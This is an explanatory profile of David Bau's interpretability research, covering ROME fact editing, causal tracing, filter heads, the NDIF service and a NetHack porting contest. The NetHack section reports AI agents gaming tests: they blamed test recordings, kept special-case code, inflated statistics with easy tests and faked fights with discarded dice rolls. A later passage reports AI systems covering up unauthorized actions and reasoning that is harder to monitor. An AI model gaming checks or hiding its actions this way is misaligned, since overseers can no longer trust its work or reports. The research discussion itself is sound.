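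Experiments with doors showed that the neurons' effect depends on the surrounding image. When the team switched on 20 door neurons at a spot on a building, a door appeared with a size, material and style that suited that building. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced no door. Later layers evidently suppressed the change, but the team could not say how.

The method also helped repair flawed pictures. A person looking through them took about ten minutes to find 20 neurons associated with visible flaws. When these neurons were switched off, human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 percent of the time. Switching off 20 random neurons instead gave 49.9 percent, about chance.

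### Rewriting a rule

Switching neurons on or off changes the picture a network is making but leaves its weights, and the rules they encode, unchanged. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Steven Liu and three colleagues changed the weights themselves, using a handful of examples chosen by a user.

They treated a layer's matrix $W$ as an associative memory. A key $k$, the activations that describe a situation, goes in, and a value $v=Wk$, which tells later layers what to draw, comes out. Suppose a user wants church towers to end in trees. The key $k_*$ is then the pattern for the top of a tower, and the value $v_*$ is the pattern for a tree. The new matrix $\hat W$ must satisfy $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ and otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible. The best solution is a rank-one change:

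$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

The column $\Lambda$ is the scaled correction to the output. In the row, $C=KK^T$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer normally receives, so $C$ records which kinds of key are common.

The matrix from the textbook example shows what $C$ does. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), and the edit should make that (5, 9). The earlier solution added 1 to both entries in the top row. Now suppose that the layer receives the key (1, 0) four times for every (0, 1):

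$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C^{-1}k_*=\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Lambda=\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.4&1.6\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix also sends (1, 1) to (5, 9), but it changes the output for the common key by only 0.4 instead of 1, and the output for the rare key by 1.6. Weighted by how often each key occurs, the squared error is 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2, compared with 5 for the earlier solution.

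### ROME and the Eiffel Tower

In 2021 Bau became a postdoctoral fellow in Martin Wattenberg's laboratory at Harvard. The same formula also worked on facts in language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. Kevin Meng, of MIT, and Bau contributed equally to the paper, and the team thanked Torralba and Wattenberg for discussions and support.

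A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to these lists. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP works on each token separately. Inside the MLP, one matrix produces the neurons' activations, and a second turns them into numbers to add to the token's list. ROME treats the activations as the key and edits the second matrix.

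Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle" reduces that to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original numbers at one token and one layer (or a few neighboring layers), and records how far the probability recovers.

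Across 1,000 facts, restoring the model's original internal values helped most in two places: the late layers at the end of the prompt, as expected because the model is about to produce the answer there, and earlier layers at the last token of the subject's name. When Meng and colleagues also froze the MLPs in their noisy state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped much, which suggests that the effect of those layers depends on the MLPs above them. They hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs retrieve what the model has stored about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

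To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME computes the key by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over different random texts placed before the name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model represents what the Eiffel Tower is. Finally, it applies the formula to one matrix, with $C$ estimated from Wikipedia.

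After this edit, the model GPT-J continued "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with the Vatican. Asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, it described a train journey to Rome. Neither prompt repeats the sentence used for the edit, so the edit changed more than the model's response to that sentence.

For a systematic test, Meng and colleagues assembled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. It checks whether the model now prefers the false answer, whether it still does when someone rewords the prompt, and whether it leaves similar subjects alone. The Louvre, for instance, should stay in Paris. These are the results for 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL:

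| Method | False answer preferred | Same, reworded prompt | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary retraining on the statement | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Retraining with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Each of the other methods failed on rewordings, damaged similar facts, or did both. ROME had a drawback that the table doesn't show. Fifteen volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the model retrained with a limit, though truer to the new fact. ROME also edited only one fact at a time, but a follow-up method, MEMIT, could make thousands of edits.

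But the model had not learned that the tower was in Rome in the way a person would. The blog post *But is it really in Rome* reports that the edit had no effect when prompts didn't name the tower. When asked about sights in Rome, the model brought up the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still put the tower there. In another test, an edit changed an actress's native language from French to English. The model answered "English" if the prompt gave her name and "French" if it described her by one of her films. Meng and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," so changing both takes two edits.

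### Where is a fact?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly the locations that causal tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that the facts were stored there.

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works better at the layer where tracing locates it, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They found no such benefit across 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

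ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But "Does Localization Inform Editing?" reports the same result for other editing methods, other measures of success, and attempts to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. In the most favorable case, tracing explained about 3 percent more of the variation. These results are strong evidence against using tracing to choose a layer.

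The result counts less against the account of how models recall facts. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, but they think it shows where information is present in a run, not where best to intervene. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already proposed something similar, that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store the fact, but not that it did before the edit.

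Bau's laboratory accepted the point in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model. A footnote cites Hase and colleagues as a reason to test edits across the layers directly.

Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still understand how the model recalls it. This is consistent with ROME's success. A rank-one change affects a single matrix, but the change's row vector has an entry for every neuron in that MLP, so one edit can alter what thousands of neurons contribute.

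It is less clear what happens to the old fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They studied cybersecurity knowledge, not single facts about landmarks. Still, a model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome for one prompt and in Paris for another has evidently kept the old fact too.

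## The Northeastern laboratory, its honors and its aims

Bau moved to Northeastern in 2022, the year the ROME paper on editing facts came out, and started a laboratory there. He lists eleven doctoral students and seven postdoctoral fellows in his CV. Three of the fellows have left: Aaron Mueller is a professor at Boston University, Sam Marks is a research scientist at Anthropic, and Chris Wendler is a research scientist at WorldLabs. Bau also supervises undergraduates, who have included Kevin Meng, a co-lead on ROME.

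In 2025 Bau received a Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives to promising early-career researchers. He was eligible 33 years after college because the fellowship counts researchers as early-career until they have tenure. In 2024 he won the Ruth and Joel Spira Award for Excellence in Teaching. He had also received a fellowship each time he started graduate school. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which later funded NDIF, gave him its Graduate Research Fellowship in 1992, and MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science gave him its Great Educators Fellowship in 2015.

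### How a language model finds the fruit

ROME dealt with single facts. In much of its later work, the laboratory has looked for general procedures that a language model can apply to many inputs. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2026), Arnab Sen Sharma, Giordano Rogers, Natalie Shapira and Bau studied how a model finds, for example, the fruit in a list given in its prompt.

The answer involves attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens through many heads that work side by side. At each token, a head computes a query, a list of numbers that determines what the head picks out. It also has a key for every token so far, which describes what is there. The head multiplies the query and a key entry by entry and adds up the results. The higher this score, the more information the head copies from that token:

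$$\text{share}_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

Here is a toy version with three items and keys of two numbers. The first number is large for fruit, and the second is large for vehicles.

| Item | Key | Share with query (1, 0) | Share with query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| peach | (4, 0) | 96% | 2% |
| bus | (0, 4) | 2% | 96% |
| chair | (0, 0) | 2% | 2% |

The query (1, 0) works as the condition "is a fruit", and (0, 1) as "is a vehicle". Replacing one query with the other changes what the head selects, while the list stays the same.

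Sen Sharma and colleagues found heads in real language models that behave much like this and named them filter heads. At certain tokens, these heads' queries encode the condition an item has to meet. The team took such a query from one prompt and inserted it while the model was processing another. According to Bau, this triggered the same filter on a new list, even when the format, language or task was different. Since the inserted query works on items that were not in the original prompt, it must encode something close to the general condition.

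If the question comes after the list, the model uses the filter heads when it reaches the question. If the question comes first, the model can instead check each item as it reads it and store a yes-or-no flag in the numbers that represent the item. Programmers call these strategies lazy and eager evaluation.

The order of a prompt can therefore determine which mechanism produces the answer. A researcher who found the filter heads and monitored only those would miss filtering that the model had already done item by item. This problem is more general in interpretability than the comparison with programming suggests, because finding one mechanism for a task, even with good causal evidence, does not rule out a second.

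### A service for opening large models

To transplant a query, a researcher has to stop a model partway through its calculation and change some numbers. One computer is enough for a small model. But Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, too much for a widely used AI chip of 2024, which held 80.

Arjun Guha, one of Bau's partners on NDIF, pointed out in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* that such experiments run a model very differently from normal commercial use. Companies build their services to return answers quickly and, for efficiency, don't expose the intermediate calculations. Even a university laboratory that could afford the chips would still have had to write much of the software itself.

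In March 2023, Bau argued for shared equipment in a talk called "AI Safety and the Need for National Deep Inference infrastructure". "Inference" means running a trained model. The NSF agreed to provide $9 million for the project, which Northeastern announced in May 2024. Northeastern writes the software, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign supplies computing power through DeltaAI, a system at its supercomputing center.

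Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a library for the programming language Python. A short request might look like this, where `model` stands for Llama 3 70B:

```
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", remote=True):
    before = model.model.layers[40].mlp.output.save()
    model.model.layers[50].mlp.output[:] = 0
    scores = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

The first line gives the prompt and directs the request to NDIF. The second saves the output of the MLP in layer 40. The third replaces the output of the MLP in layer 50 with zeros, and the last saves the scores for every possible next token. NNsight sends these instructions to a server that has already loaded the model, so the model never runs on the researcher's own computer. The server carries out the instructions as it runs the model, then sends back the two saved results. If the researcher repeats the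 request without the third line, the difference in the scores shows how much the layer 50 MLP mattered to the answer.

Because the server keeps the model loaded, many people can share one copy, each sending different instructions. Users can also ask for gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change in one number would affect the result.

Northeastern University quotes Bau comparing NDIF to an MRI machine in full resolution: "We can read every single neuron at every single moment." The comparison fairly describes the access NDIF gives, but researchers still have to work out what the numbers mean. NDIF can't open ChatGPT or Gemini, because OpenAI and Google do not release the weights. It offers models from companies that do, such as Meta and Mistral, and findings from these may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

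NDIF still operates, and Bau now says it is aimed at models with around a trillion weights, which would fill about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. NDIF and Cadenza Labs are running Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect when an AI lies. In October 2025 Bau gave a talk on a "European Deep Inference Fabric". A public service for open models is a natural project for Bau, who had wanted instant messaging to run on open protocols. This time public money from the NSF pays for the service and no company can close it to suit a product plan, although the NSF could stop its funding.

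Bau has also taken his case for openness to the government. In March 2025 he, Tom McGrath, Sarah Schwettmann and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to a White House request for ideas with a policy paper, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. The title presents interpretability as a means to the administration's own goal, American dominance in AI.

### What interpretability is for

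When speaking for himself, Bau usually gives a different reason. He told Abi Olvera of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2025 that he cares about transparency "because we have responsibility for the systems we make". This is the engineer's view that people who build something should know how it works, whether or not it has done any harm yet.

He set out a fuller view that December at an interpretability workshop, where he had been asked to comment on a blog post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), the published version of the talk, groups his laboratory's research under three purposes.

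One aim is to detect deception. Ordinary tests measure what a model writes, while interpretability researchers can check whether that matches what the model represents internally. Bau cites work by Marks and others on auditing models for hidden objectives. But he doubts that a model is lying just because it has a hidden objective or avoids a topic its makers trained it to avoid. A lie is an attempt to make someone believe something false, so a researcher looking for one would need to know how a model represents other people's beliefs.

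*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2026), a paper from Bau's laboratory by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, examines how a model keeps what is true in a story separate from what each character believes. In these stories, characters change the state of objects and may or may not see what others do. Prakash and colleagues found that the model attaches identifiers to the characters, objects and states, and uses them to retrieve the right state when asked a question. If the story explains who could observe whom, the model adds that information in a further step. Deliberate deception would probably require the ability to track false beliefs, but tracking one in a story is still far from trying to cause one in a user.

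Bau considers expanding human understanding the most important purpose, and he thinks researchers do too little of it. He worries that people will stop knowing and thinking about things if machines do it for them, a concern that goes back to his work on Pencil Code. As an example of what to do instead, he cites a paper by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Teaching a few grandmasters is only a small start on addressing his concern. Bau notes that the paper did not come from his laboratory, though he served on Schut's doctoral committee.

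The last purpose is scientific. Bau argues that for thousands of years humans were the only example of rational thought, and that AI now provides a second, which researchers can take apart to investigate what thinking, belief and meaning are. He also says that thinking machines disprove the philosophers who held that only humans can reason. That assumes the machines think in the relevant sense, which is one of the questions he wants the research to answer.

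He had come to defend this third purpose. A week earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) had announced that their team at Google DeepMind was giving up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead work directly on obstacles to a good outcome from advanced AI, choose those it was especially well placed to overcome, and measure progress by experiment. It had already reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, so it had reason to doubt that understanding pursued for its own sake would be useful.

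Bau replied with a story about glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles. Bau calls this work pragmatic glassmaking and is grateful for it. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to improve the new Dutch spyglass. Venice's senators valued the instrument because it showed ships hours before anyone could see them by eye. Galileo then pointed it at the sky and found moons around Jupiter.

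A reader named Davi objected in the comments that Galileo had not acted out of idle curiosity, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and mentioned the dispute over whether the Earth moves around the Sun. This correction makes the history more accurate, but it also brings Bau's position closer to Nanda's, since Galileo chose his problem well, had better telescopes than other observers, and got a clear answer. They still differ on whether a problem must also have a foreseeable use. Galileo's success shows that a problem without one can be very valuable, but not how often this happens, because we don't hear about the curious people who found nothing.

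Events since then have strengthened the practical case. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning, which developers have relied on, is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such incidents, investigators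 want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

That is the detection Bau put first on his list but ranked below human understanding. He still gives it attention, and titled his talk at a June 2026 workshop "What Does an AI Think That the AI Does Not Say?" At Anthropic, Lindsey keeps basic science among the team's priorities. The two sides differ mainly in how they would divide the effort.

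For universities, Bau's position is more convincing, and Nanda's own advice to work where one has an advantage supports it. Companies have the newest models, the records of what went wrong, and a pressing need to fix it. A university laboratory has none of these, but it can spend years on a question that no product depends on. If companies do less of that work, academic research on it becomes more valuable. The argument is weaker as advice to companies, which have to decide now whether a model is safe to release.

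### A contest to port NetHack

Bau's laboratory also wants people and AI models to develop software together, with each learning from the other. In 2026 he tried this with NetHack, a dungeon game that programmers have been extending for more than four decades. Its screen is made of text characters, such as `@` for the player, `u` for a pony and `Z` for a zombie. Version 5.0, released on May 2, has 442,901 lines of C and Lua code. Four days later, in *The Teleport Contest*, Bau (2026) invited anyone to rewrite the game in readable JavaScript that would run in a web browser and play exactly like the original.

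The judge replays 88 recorded games, half of them secret, and awards a point each time the new version shows the same screen as the original after a keystroke. A perfect score is about 22,000. In a second phase, contestants must match a slightly changed NetHack, and the judge divides their score by a penalty that grows with the amount of code they alter, which favors programs that are easy to maintain.

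Bau knew how hard the task was because he had spent four months failing at it. A single AI agent had ported Rogue, an older and smaller game, in 85 minutes. With NetHack, a group of agents had a playable version within two weeks, but then got stuck for three weeks with about 18 test games failing because the JavaScript was not waiting properly for the player's keystrokes. Instead of fixing this, the agents blamed the test recordings and wrote elaborate code to shift events from one step to another, which they justified with a concept they had made up, "sparse boundary frames". When Bau told them to remove the code, many tests that had passed only because of it failed, so the agents put it back.

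With a lot of guidance from Bau, the agents reduced the failures to three. The number stayed at three while they recorded easy new tests that made the statistics look better. Traces of the mistaken idea were all over the program, in comments and even variable names, and kept leading the agents back to it. Bau threw away more than 200,000 lines and started again.

By July the contest had given him a clearer example. In one recorded game, a knight's pony bites a zombie and destroys it. Bau (2026), in *Hunting Zombies*, compares two entries that reproduce the screens perfectly, one by Florian Brand and one by Owen Lockwood. AI agents wrote the code for both. The hidden state of the game after the fight was different:

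| | Original | Lockwood | Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie's hit points | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2, but removed |
| Pony's hit points | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

Lockwood's program subtracts the damage from the zombie's hit points, finds that none are left, and lets the pony grow stronger from its victory. Brand's program has a special case for saddled ponies that prints the right messages and deletes the zombie without damaging it. It also rolls dice and ignores the results, because the contest's tools track how many random numbers a program draws. A human reviewer would reject this code at once, but would first have to find it among the roughly 130,000 lines that Brand's agent had produced in five weeks.

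Lockwood had given his agent a different target. He changed the original game to record hidden facts after every keystroke, such as each monster's position and hit points, and had the JavaScript version record the same facts. Any difference between the two records now counted as an error, even in a fight that looked right. A third program, which he called his oracle, found the first difference and identified the part of the original code responsible.

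On July 14 Brand led the category for code written mainly by AI, and Lockwood was fourth. But Brand's near-perfect score on the public games fell sharply on the secret ones, while Lockwood's fell much less. In one secret game, Brand's program misplaced a monster by three squares for sixty keystrokes, but every screen was still correct because the monster was in the dark.

Bau concludes that when a program is too long to read, people should decide "which unspoken facts must remain true" instead of trying to review every line. They should then make those facts visible so that errors show up early. He calls this the interpretability problem without a neural network.

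The advice is sensible, but two entries are thin evidence for it. Lockwood also organized his agent's work around the functions of the original program and blocked changes that made earlier results worse, so the oracle may not be the only reason for his results. Tracking random numbers was also a way to check what the screen doesn't show, and Brand's agent passed that check with discarded dice rolls, without simulating the fight. An agent could fake hit points too, at least in the games it can see.

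The comparison with neural networks also leaves out that Lockwood's method was possible because he could look up the correct hit points in the original game. A language model has no original version that shows what its activations ought to be, and most new software has no original to copy either. There, people have to work out for themselves which hidden facts matter and what their correct values are.

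The first phase closed on November 29. The ten best teams advance to the second, and their final entries are due on December 31. The second phase will test Bau's conclusion better than the July scores did. If the new version of NetHack changes how monsters fight, a program that calculates damage should need a few new lines, while one with a special case for each recorded fight may need hundreds.
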